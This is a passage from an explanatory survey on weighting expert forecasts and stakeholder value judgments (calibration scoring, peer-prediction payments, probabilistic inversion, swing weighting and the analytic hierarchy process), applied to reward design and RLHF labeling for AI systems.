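In the Great Lakes study, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, and only two received any weight. One had a calibration score of 0.45 and a product of 0.124, which gave her 65% of the weight. The other had 0.10 and 0.068, and got 35%. The lowest calibration score on the panel was below one in 100 million. Averaging all nine experts equally produced a calibration score of 0.04, compared with 0.93 for the weighted average. On the study's main questions, the two methods gave similar medians, but the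 equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

"Averaging" here means averaging the probabilities, not the quantiles. In an example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes in. Averaging the probabilities spreads them over both ranges, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging the quantiles is a common mistake and often hurts calibration. In 18 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05.

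### The record on real panels

Most experts score badly. Of the 320 experts in those 33 panels, held between 2006 and March 2015, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. All were established specialists selected to answer questions about their own fields.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 panels when tested on the same questions that set the weights. Its typical product of calibration and information was 3.4 times as high. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the analyst picked the weights and the cutoff to do well on those questions.

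Cross-validation is a fairer test. With ten calibration questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight of them. For each choice, Colson and Cooke set the weights with the eight questions and scored the combined answers on the other two. They then averaged the results. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.001. The typical advantage was a factor of 1.4, down from 3.4 without cross-validation.

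Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 panels with 530 experts, and performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the panels. Its average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower (0.43 versus 0.54), so its advantage came entirely from higher information scores. The calibration loss is modest, since even an expert whose probabilities are exactly right would average about 0.5. Cooke and colleagues add that doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the ranges.

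Whether this is a good trade depends on what the estimate is for. Someone choosing between two projects may find a range half as wide much more useful, while someone deciding how high to build a flood wall may care more about avoiding surprises and could reasonably prefer equal weights.

In the same study, Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts' full distributions predict better than their best guesses alone. Across 570 known quantities, a simple average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of the equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted ones. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%, but the ratios mean that using the distributions made errors 32% and 39% smaller.

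Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12% (1.46/1.65 = 0.88), and this part of the comparison favored it over equal weighting because it was tested on the same questions that set the weights.

One of the questions shows how the improvement can arise. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, probably because a few very high guesses pulled it up, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

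### Are some experts really better?

Performance weighting makes sense only if the differences between experts' scores reflect more than luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each calibration question among the panel's members, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of 49 panels. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in 20 panels, while only two or three would be expected if the experts differed only by luck.

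This is convincing evidence that some experts did consistently better than others across a set of questions. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The test also can't show whether the differences last, because each expert's answers came from a single elicitation. An expert who was tired throughout the session would look the same as one who is always overconfident. Asking the same experts new calibration questions a few months later would help tell the two apart.

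### Objections and replies

The argument over cross-validation began in 2008, when Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily happen by chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method on larger sets and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in a set of 28 panels but not in a set of 40.

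Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80%, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and get equal weight, so their combined estimate is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert scores four times as well as the second, so their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The combined chance of heads is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction.

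The reply is sound, and holding out two questions in ten should cause some of the same bias. If so, performance weighting did better in most of the later tests even though the bias worked against it. Colson and Cooke also report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ a lot from those of the standard software. But Cooke invented the classical model and co-wrote both of the main reviews that support it, so it helps that the data are public and that others have used them. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 earlier panels. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of the resulting predictions. This is useful evidence because the classical model doesn't choose its weights to make the median accurate.

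A more serious weakness is the small number of calibration questions. The 33 panels had between 7 and 17, and most had ten. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one changed four of her medians to match the true values exactly. This lowered her score from 0.83 to 0.39, because the scoring rule counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it. For the same reason, an expert whose median is exactly right on nine of ten questions could score 0.003, as in the table above.

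Exact hits like these are rare, but the example shows that a difference between two good scores means little. Hanea and Nane show that the chi-square approximation is poor with only ten questions. They recommend using at least 15 and treating the calibration score as a rough indication.

Critics also object that a panel's result can end up being one person's opinion. Depending on the type of weights, a single expert received all the weight in 13 to 15 of the 33 panels. Colson and Cooke reply that this usually happens because adding other experts would only dilute the best expert's judgments. The later data partly support this. In cross-validation, the typical advantage over equal weighting was a factor of 2.0 in panels where one expert had all the weight, and 1.4 in the others.

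The choice of that expert can depend heavily on which calibration questions are used, though. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one study.

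Another defense from Hanea and Nane is that an expert with zero weight still contributes, because everyone's answers help set the overall range for each question. In an earlier ice-sheet study, removing one zero-weight expert lowered the combined calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. This is weak support, because Hanea and Nane themselves advise that a difference of that size means little with so few questions.

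Hemming and colleagues provide more independent evidence of how much weighting helps. Fifty-eight volunteers in eight groups used the IDEA protocol, mostly by email, to predict 13 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching. The table shows the results for the middle-ranked group under three ways of combining answers.

| Combination | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
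|---|---|---|---|
| Average of quantiles | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 |
| Average of distributions, equal weights | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Average of distributions, performance weights with the best cutoff | 0.36 | 1.56–1.68 | 0.50–0.60 |

Each column gives its own median, so the first two don't multiply exactly to the third. Performance weighting again produced more informative answers without losing calibration, but the test used the same questions that set the weights. In some groups, the weighted best estimate was further from the truth than the middle-ranked individual's. All eight groups answered the same questions, so this is closer to one case study than eight. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that it isn't guaranteed in other cases.

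They also had trouble finding calibration questions because, although scientists monitor the reef closely, few measurements were due within three to six months. A team that can't find suitable questions can still weight its experts equally, which usually beats picking one expert by reputation. According to Hemming and colleagues, 5 to 12 people are typically enough, and larger groups add little.

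A similar record is hard to find for Delphi or SHELF, which don't require calibration questions. Evaluations from 2025 or 2026 are also hard to find for any of the four protocols, although people still maintain the tools. The University of Sheffield lists a new version of the SHELF software from April 2026.

### Facts, forecasts and values

Even for facts, the evidence of experts' accuracy covers only the calibration questions. Researchers consult experts about quantities they can't measure, and those quantities usually stay unknown. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed them in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. Applying the results to the real questions assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will do well on those too.

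That assumption is reasonable when the questions are similar, but skill doesn't always carry over. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts judged both single quantities and how strongly two quantities are related. Experts who did better at one task tended to do worse at the other. Hanea and Nane therefore recommend that calibration questions have exactly the same format as the real ones.

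Expert elicitation is also meant for facts in the form of quantities and probabilities, as the developers of IDEA describe it in Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?*. Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal case, because someone could measure it in theory but not in practice. The robot's chance of a collision is this kind of fact, and after enough deliveries anyone could count the collisions and see whose range was right. But no count could show that one collision is as bad as 500 late parcels rather than 2,000, so the calibration score can't be calculated for such an answer. Whether people's value judgments can be scored in some other way is a separate question.

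A designer can still use these protocols for part of her problem. If she asks a panel how large the collision penalty should be, two experts with identical values may give different answers. One may say 2,000 because he expects collisions to cause serious injuries, and the other may say 500 because he expects only bruises. The Great Lakes researchers kept predictions separate from values by asking experts for quantities such as the number of days people would spend fishing with and without the invasive species. They converted the answers into money afterwards and estimated a loss of $138 million a year. The robot's designer could likewise ask a panel how often collisions would injure someone and how badly, and decide separately how many late parcels such an injury is worth.

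## Weighting people's value judgments when no true answer exists

The classical model can't score value judgments because they have no known answers. Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, point out that more evidence won't settle a disagreement about values, because people can't learn from observation how to revise their values and no procedure makes those values converge. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for known answers, most of which measure something useful but not whether one person's values deserve more weight than another's.

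### Splitting off the factual part

The simplest substitute is to separate the factual estimates from the value judgments, as the Great Lakes researchers did, and score people only on the factual estimates. Suppose a panel estimates that 2% of the delivery robot's collisions would cause a serious injury and the rest only bruises. Another group decides that a serious injury is as bad as 20,000 late parcels and a bruise as bad as 100. A collision is then as bad as 0.02 × 20,000 + 0.98 × 100 = 498 late parcels. If the panel had estimated 10% instead of 2%, a collision would be as bad as 2,090 late parcels. Calibration questions about injuries can help the developer choose between the two estimates.

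The figures of 20,000 and 100 are still unscored. Giving the best forecasters more say over them would mean assuming that people who are good at predicting injuries are also better judges of how much injuries matter. Separating forecasts from value judgments also works only if each outcome is described completely, because someone who reads "serious injury" and imagines a lifelong disability is still making a forecast.

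### Weighting by consistency

The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, from 2003, needs no correct answers. It assumes that a good judge responds differently to different items and similarly to the same item on different occasions:

index = variation between items / variation between repeats of the same item

Suppose two people each rate the harm in four AI answers twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Clara has sensible views, but her two ratings of the same answer often differ. Omar rates consistently, but he judges harm by how rude an answer sounds, so he gives a low rating to a polite answer that recommends a dangerous drug dose.

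| | Spelling mistake | Rude remark | Wrong date | Dangerous dose | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0, 10 | 10, 30 | 15, 35 | 80, 100 | 17 |
| Omar | 18, 22 | 88, 92 | 18, 22 | 8, 12 | 342 |

Clara's averages for the four answers are 5, 20, 25 and 90, and her overall average is 35. The squared distances from 35 add up to 4,250. For the numerator, we multiply this sum by the number of repeats and divide by one less than the number of answers, which gives 2 × 4,250 / 3 = 2,833. For the denominator, we square the difference between each pair of repeats, halve it and average the results, which gives 162.5. Her index is 2,833 / 162.5, or about 17. Omar's numerator is similar (2,733), but his denominator is only 8.

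If a developer weighted the two by their indexes, Omar would get 95% of the weight. The combined ratings would be 87 for the rude remark and 14 for the dangerous dose.

The index has done reasonably well on tasks with known answers. When 20 students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, their rankings by the index and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46. For 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68. But everyone in each test had the same goal, so few people would be precise about the wrong thing. The index's developers accept that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct judgment.

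The index is also higher for people who see larger differences between the answers, which is a problem for values because the developer is trying to find out whether those differences exist. Suppose Grace repeats her ratings as precisely as Omar does but thinks the four answers are about equally harmful, with average ratings of 48, 50, 50 and 52. Her index is 0.7, and Omar's is about 500 times as high only because he sees larger differences.

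### Scoring answers against other people's answers

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A developer might therefore want to pay them for honest answers. But paying them to match the majority can backfire, because people who expect to be in the minority earn more by hiding their opinions.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking two questions. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of her score is

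score = ln(actual share giving her answer / share the group predicted)

and a second part rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of people say a joke is harmful, but the group predicted 20%. Those who said "harmful" score ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and those who said "harmless" score ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. A minority answer can therefore earn more than a majority one.

Honest answers score better because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who finds the joke harmful might predict that 35% of people will agree, while someone who doesn't might predict 15%. Each of them expects the group to underestimate how common their own answer is. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about the population.

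This rewards honesty, but it doesn't measure the quality of anyone's values. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same main score, whether they thought carefully or guessed.

**Bonus and penalty.** *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) describes a way to pay people for comparisons without asking them for predictions. Suppose a labeler says A is better than B. The payment depends on how a second person compared another item, C, with B and how a third person compared C with A. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. The labeler earns 2 points if C beat B and lost to A, loses 2 points if C lost to B and beat A, and gets nothing otherwise. Someone who answers at random averages zero points.

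Chen and colleagues applied the formula to existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 women of similar age and background. Over 75% would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half for random answers. The researchers chose a similar group because the proof assumes that it doesn't matter who makes each comparison. They warn that this assumption may fail for polarized questions such as political opinions. In their example, a person who loves new technology may earn more by misreporting if her payment depends on two people who prefer cheap, reliable phones.

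**Agreement on rankings.** *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the newest scheme, which is simpler. People rank several items, and each person earns a point for every pair she orders the same way as a peer and loses a point for every pair she orders differently. For example, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each person earns one point.

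The scheme rewards agreement, but labelers still do best by answering honestly if there is one underlying order that everyone perceives with some error. A labeler who thinks A is better than B should then expect her peers to agree more often than not, because her own impression is evidence about that order. Honest answers also give her the best chance of reaching any particular score, which matters if she needs a minimum score to be rehired. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) had found in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that no earlier scheme guaranteed this without strong assumptions.

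People with different values don't share an underlying order. Suppose 70% of labelers rank a blunt truth above a kind evasion, and one of the other 30% knows this. For that pair, she expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points per peer if she is honest and +0.4 if she lies. Labelers could also earn points by agreeing on something irrelevant, such as by always ranking the longer answer first. The researchers acknowledge this danger, giving the example of people who rank peer reviews by the authors' institutions.

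In both sushi tests, the researchers calculated payments from rankings people had already given. The tests show that real rankings would earn more than random ones, but they don't show how people behave when their pay depends on the formula.

**Strategic labelers.** Other work studies labelers who care about the resulting model and distort their answers to influence it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that such labelers can manipulate standard RLHF and proposed a training method that nearly removes the incentive to do so, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026). *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) instead proposes charging each labeler for the harm her report does to the others. Manyika,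 Wooldridge and Gan propose a payment scheme meant to encourage both effort and honesty in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, but they had not yet proved that it works.

A developer who has some trusted answers may not need these methods. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that occasionally checking a person's answers against a trusted evaluator's gives stronger incentives than many peer-based schemes, with fewer checks. Spot checks make sense for questions such as whether an answer contains a factual error. But if the question is how bad the error is, they reward people for matching the trusted evaluator's own values.

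### Inferring who is reliable

A statistical method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 estimates the correct answers and each rater's accuracy together. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority's answer for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of items on which she gave that answer.
3. Vote again, giving each rater a weight of ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)).
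4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 60% gets 0.4, so the first rater outweighs five raters like the second. This weighting makes sense when the question has a correct answer and most raters are trying to find it, for example when they check whether a medical answer gives the right dose.

When the labels are value judgments, the method treats disagreement as error. If a labeler disagrees with the estimated answer on 80% of prompts, her estimated accuracy is 20% and her weight is −1.4. Her vote that a prompt is harmless then counts as evidence that it is harmful. Yet she may be sincere and belong to a group that makes up a third of the population but only a tenth of the labelers.

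Some later models let raters differ in how high a score they give for the same level of harm, so a strict rater doesn't look inaccurate. But later models usually still assume that each item has one true level of harm. A model that allows several groups, each with its own view, would be fairer to dissenters, but the developer would still have to decide how much each group should count.

### Fitting a population of values

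Neslo and Cooke don't look for one correct set of values. They estimate how values vary across a population, using a technique called probabilistic inversion:

1. People choose from small sets of options, or rank them.
2. A program generates many imaginary people with random values.
3. It works out what each imaginary person would choose.
4. It raises the weight of imaginary people whose choices are too rare and lowers the weight of those whose choices are too common, until the totals match the real data.

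In their example, when the options are A, B and C, 50% of real people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. When the options are B, C and D, 25% choose B, 50% choose C and 25% choose D. The program starts with only ten imaginary people, each with 10% of the weight.

| Choices from the two sets | Imaginary people | Weight at the start | After matching the first set | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
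| A, then B | 1 | 10% | 25% | 14.5% |
| A, then C | 1 | 10% | 25% | 35.5% |
| B, then B | 2 | 20% | 20% | 10.5% |
| B, then D | 1 | 10% | 10% | 19.5% |
| C, then C | 4 | 40% | 16% | 14.5% |
| C, then D | 1 | 10% | 4% | 5.5% |

At the start, the people who choose A from the first set have 20% of the weight. The target is 50%, so the program multiplies their weights by 2.5. After similar changes for B and C, the first set matches but the second doesn't, because 45% now choose B from it instead of 25%. Correcting the second set disturbs the first, so the program alternates between them until both match, which takes 17 rounds.

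Neslo and Cooke used the method for health states described by six attributes with three levels each, which gives 729 possible states. That is far too many to rank, so people ranked 17 of them in five overlapping groups of five. Some pairs appeared in two groups, which let the researchers spot anyone who reversed an earlier answer. Each imaginary person was a set of six weights, one per attribute. *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses* (Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues, 2010) applied the same approach to experts' rankings of how severe diseases from animals would be.

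The method's main advantage is that researchers can test it by fitting the weights to some of the answers and checking whether those weights predict the rest. Neslo and Cooke complain that such tests are almost absent from work on stakeholder preferences. The rubric weights in AI training could also benefit from them.

This approach has two limits. First, the real data contain only choices and rankings, so the program can't distinguish imaginary people who would answer alike but differ in how much they care. The sizes of their values come partly from the random starting values and the assumption that a state's value is a weighted sum. Second, the result is a population of weights, which the developer still has to combine into the single set required for a reward function.

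### Putting different people on one scale

Combining people's numbers requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose Elena thinks one collision is as bad as 2,000 late parcels, and Farid thinks it is as bad as 500. The average is 1,250 late parcels. If they state the same views in collisions instead, one late parcel is as bad as 1/2,000 of a collision for Elena and 1/500 for Farid. The average is then 1/800, so a collision is as bad as 800 late parcels.

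The earlier shortcut prevents one late parcel but carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a collision. If a collision is as bad as 1,250 late parcels, the expected loss from a collision is 1.25 late parcels, so the robot should avoid the shortcut. If a collision is as bad as 800 late parcels, the expected loss is 0.8, so the robot should take it. The average of 1,250 assumes that a late parcel is equally bad for both people, while the average of 800 assumes that a collision is equally bad for both.

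The same thing happens when people weight several attributes. Suppose Elena gives accuracy 7 points, warmth 2 and brevity 1, while Farid gives each attribute 20. Answer X is one unit more accurate than answer Y, but Y is one unit warmer and one unit briefer. Elena prefers X by 7 − 2 − 1 = 4 points, and Farid prefers Y by 20 + 20 − 20 = 20 points.

| Scale | Elena's preference for X | Farid's preference for X | Sum | Group's choice |
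|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 4 | −20 | −16 | Y |
| Each person's weights sum to 1 | 0.40 | −0.33 | 0.07 | X |
| Each person's weight vector has length 1 | 0.54 | −0.58 | −0.03 | Y |

The original points favor Farid only because he used bigger numbers. To make the weights sum to 1, we divide Elena's by 10 and Farid's by 60. To give each vector a length of 1, we divide by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 7.3 for Elena and 34.6 for Farid. Dividing by length favors people like Farid who spread their weight evenly, because one large weight adds more to the length than several small weights with the same total, and a greater length shrinks the weights more.

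Another option, as with standardized ratings, is to divide each person's scores by the spread of those scores over a set of answers. The result depends on which answers are in the set. If accuracy, warmth and brevity vary independently and by equal amounts, the spread is proportional to the length of the person's weight vector, and the group chooses Y. If accurate answers are always warm and brief too, the spread is proportional to the sum of the weights, and the group chooses X. Adding examples to a dataset could therefore change the group's choice even if nobody's values changed.

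Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, treat people's values as comparable only if some common unit adds the same amount to everyone's score, whatever else they have. More than one such unit may exist, and different units generally lead to different group preferences. The choice between them then has to rest on economic or moral grounds. They don't claim that a shared unit reveals how strongly people feel.

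The choice matters a lot when people agree on the direction of a preference but not its size. Wojtowicz and colleagues found this pattern in the kidney data and in choices about where a charity should send surplus food. In trolley problems and comparisons of chatbot answers, people more often disagreed about the direction.

### Whether consistent people should count for more

Developers may give consistent people extra weight without meaning to. Suppose a developer fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person. Elena chooses the accurate answer over the warm one 99% of the time, so her model scores the accurate answer 4.6 higher. Farid chooses the warm answer 80% of the time, so his model scores the warm answer 1.4 higher. If the developer adds the two models' scores, Elena counts for more than three times as much as Farid, even though he may care just as much and choose less consistently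 because he is more easily distracted.

There is a good statistical reason to give noisy answers less weight. If two people have the same values and one answers more precisely, relying more on her answers gives a better estimate of what both of them want. The developer can also discount answers that reflect no preference without overriding anyone's preferences.

The argument fails when consistent and inconsistent people have different values. Keeping only the consistent raters of harmful prompts raised the average rating, so the filter also changed which opinions the panel represented. Some of the most consistent people in the kidney study had simplified the question by considering fewer features. People who see merit in both sides of a hard case will also answer less consistently than people who see merit in only one.

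Developers would do better to separate how accurately they know a person's values from how much those values should count. They can improve accuracy by asking more questions. For example, a developer can average several answers from an inconsistent person, ask a more consistent person once, and give both people the same weight. This costs more, but the inconsistent person's values still count equally. Averaging works only if her errors are random. It also makes sense to exclude people who clearly didn't read the questions.

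Equal weight should also mean equal weight per person. Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the resulting model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question the way a randomly drawn labeler would. Someone who labels 1,000 pairs is ten times as likely to be drawn as someone who labels 100.

If every person has the same chance of being drawn, nobody can gain by exaggerating, because only the direction of each preference matters. The method therefore ignores how much people care, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care intensely about something and most others lean slightly the other way. Taking intensity into account would protect the few, but it would also give everyone a reason to overstate how much they care.

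Equal weights may still leave some people badly off. In a dataset with 2,387 labelers, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated that some would be worse off than if the model had chosen at random, both when it maximized the equally weighted total and when it followed a randomly drawn person. They therefore consider a floor that no one's welfare may fall below. The floor gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it, and protecting a small number of them accounts for most of the welfare that everyone else loses. This is a more defensible reason for unequal weights than consistency, because it depends on what people stand to lose rather than on how steadily they answer questions.

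## Case studies of structured weight elicitation

Most reward designers choose weights by trial and error. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, instead use fixed procedures to elicit weights from people. Researchers have started adapting these procedures to AI.

### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, a person judges how much it would matter to move each attribute from its worst level to its best. The designer of the delivery robot could do it like this:

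1. She chooses the attributes and a realistic worst and best level for each. Suppose the average delay could fall from 60 minutes to 20, damaged parcels from 20 per thousand to none, and energy use from 2 kWh per delivery to 1.
2. She imagines a robot at the worst level on all three and picks the one improvement she would most like to make. She picks the delay, so that swing scores 100 points.
3. She scores the other swings relative to the first. Preventing the damage seems 60% as valuable to her, so it scores 60, and saving the energy scores 20.
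4. She divides each score by the total, 180, to get weights that add up to 1.
5. She divides each weight by the size of its swing to get the reward for a single unit.

| Attribute | Swing | Points | Weight | Reward per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 60 → 20 minutes | 100 | 0.56 | −0.0139 per minute |
| Damaged parcels | 20 → 0 per thousand | 60 | 0.33 | −0.0167 per damaged parcel in a thousand |
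| Energy per delivery | 2 → 1 kWh | 20 | 0.11 | −0.111 per kWh |

If the robot receives its reward after every delivery, the penalty for one damaged parcel has to be 1,000 times the figure in the table, or about 16.7.

The table implies trade-offs that the designer never stated, and she can use them to check her answers, much as an indifference point can expose a bad driving reward. One damaged parcel in a thousand counts as much as 0.0167 / 0.0139 = 1.2 minutes of average delay. She can ask herself whether she would make each of a thousand customers wait 1.2 minutes longer to save one parcel. If she would accept up to three minutes, she should have given the parcel swing 150 points and ranked it above the delay.

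The calculation assumes that every minute of delay matters equally and that the three attributes simply add up.

### Forgetting the range

Suppose the designer learns that the worst robot would damage only 10 parcels per thousand, not 20. The swing is now half as large, so it should score 30 points. If she still gives it 60 because "damage is important", one damaged parcel in a thousand counts as much as 2.4 minutes of average delay, twice as much as before, although her values haven't changed.

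People often fail to adjust an attribute's weight to the range of values it covers. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments comparing three ways of asking for weights. When people directly rated how important each attribute was, their weights did not adjust to the range. Swing weights and weights from trade-off questions did adjust, but too little. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-off questions 0.63 to 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment with both methods they tested, averaging 0.34 on the index.

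Monat illustrates how weighting can go wrong with an example in which a buyer chooses between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. She gives price a weight of 0.7 because it matters to her, and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the analyst rescales each attribute so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, the cheapest car scores 7 overall and the most expensive scores 3. The $200 price difference outweighs the fact that the most expensive car is the best on every other attribute.

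Monat lets people keep their general sense of importance and gives them wider scales to match. Buyers name prices they would consider excellent and terrible, such as $12,000 and $20,000, and the three cars' prices then fall close together near the middle of the scale. He tried both approaches with 42 students and staff at his university, using cars with similarly small price differences. Swing weights led six people to rank the cheapest car above the middle one, while the wide scales led nobody to do so. Monat counts those six rankings as errors, but the cheapest car cost $100 less and was only slightly worse in fuel economy and style, so some buyers could sensibly prefer it. He also chose cars for which he expected swing weights to do badly. Of the participants, 67% preferred his method and 21% preferred swing weighting. This result is more informative, since people who find a method confusing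 will probably use it less carefully.

Someone writing a rubric for AI answers makes the same mistake if she gives 9 points to a criterion about a minor date because accuracy is important. She has scored the importance of accuracy in general rather than the difference between getting that date right and getting it wrong.

### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty introduced the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s. In this method, a person compares attributes two at a time, saying which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

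Suppose the robot's designer says that delay is twice as important as damage, damage is three times as important as energy, and delay is five times as important as energy. The first two answers imply that the third should be six, so her answers conflict slightly. The process finds compromise weights of 0.58 for delay, 0.31 for damage and 0.11 for energy. The third comparison gives the analyst a check that the shortest form of swing weighting lacks, since a large conflict would be a sign that something is wrong.

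The main objection to the process is that its usual question doesn't mention ranges. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US organ transplant system uses the process to set priorities among patients. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important if all else is equal. A sensible answer would depend on whether the distance is 50 miles or 1,000. The question resembles the direct importance ratings in Fischer's experiments, where people ignored ranges, so the answers may have the same flaw.

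The scale is also too short for some comparisons. If one collision is as bad as 500 late parcels, a respondent cannot express that with a single answer between 1 and 9.

A third criticism is that adding an option can reverse the order of the others. Suppose speed and care have equal weight, robot B is three times as good as robot A on speed, and A is four times as good as B on care. The original version of the process divides a total score of 1 between the robots on each attribute, so A gets (0.25 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.53 and B gets 0.48. Adding an exact copy of A changes these shares, and A drops to 0.32 and B to 0.36. B now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of either robot has changed. A reward designer can avoid this problem by using the process only to weight attributes, not to score options.

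*Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) describes the analytic hierarchy process and swing weighting as technically equally suitable. The study used swing weighting because it needs few comparisons and non-experts can follow it easily. With ten attributes, comparing every pair takes 45 judgments, while swing weighting takes nine after the person has picked the most valuable swing.

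### Splitting an attribute

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. If the designer replaces "damaged parcels" with "crushed parcels" and "wet parcels", she should give the two new swings a total of 60 points, the same as the original, but she may well give them 40 each. Damage then has 80 points out of 200, and its weight rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the same three objectives when they were split into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives split into more attributes received significantly more weight. This happened with several weighting methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from people's judgments of whole options.

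There are two related explanations. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* suggests that people's numbers mostly reflect the order of the attributes. Someone who writes 100, 80 and 60 may mean only first, second and third. In that case, the numbers look cardinal but are only ordinal, so dividing them by their total produces misleading weights.

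Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, caution that averages over a large group can't show that individuals have this bias, because averages tend toward equal weights even if few people weight the attributes equally. Their objection concerns the size and cause of the effect in individuals. A developer who uses group averages would still get weights that depend on the list of attributes.

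The problem is easy to overlook in a rubric, where a writer can always think of one more criterion. If a rubric has five criteria for tone and one for accuracy, all weighted equally, tone makes up five sixths of the reward.

### Eleven people and a university's energy supply

In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) used swing weighting to study how a large German university could supply its campus with energy without carbon emissions. They first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students and staff, about what mattered to them, and turned the answers into 11 measurable attributes. A computer model then produced 691 possible energy systems. The researchers worked out the best and worst level of each attribute across those systems before asking for swing weights, so every swing had a definite range.

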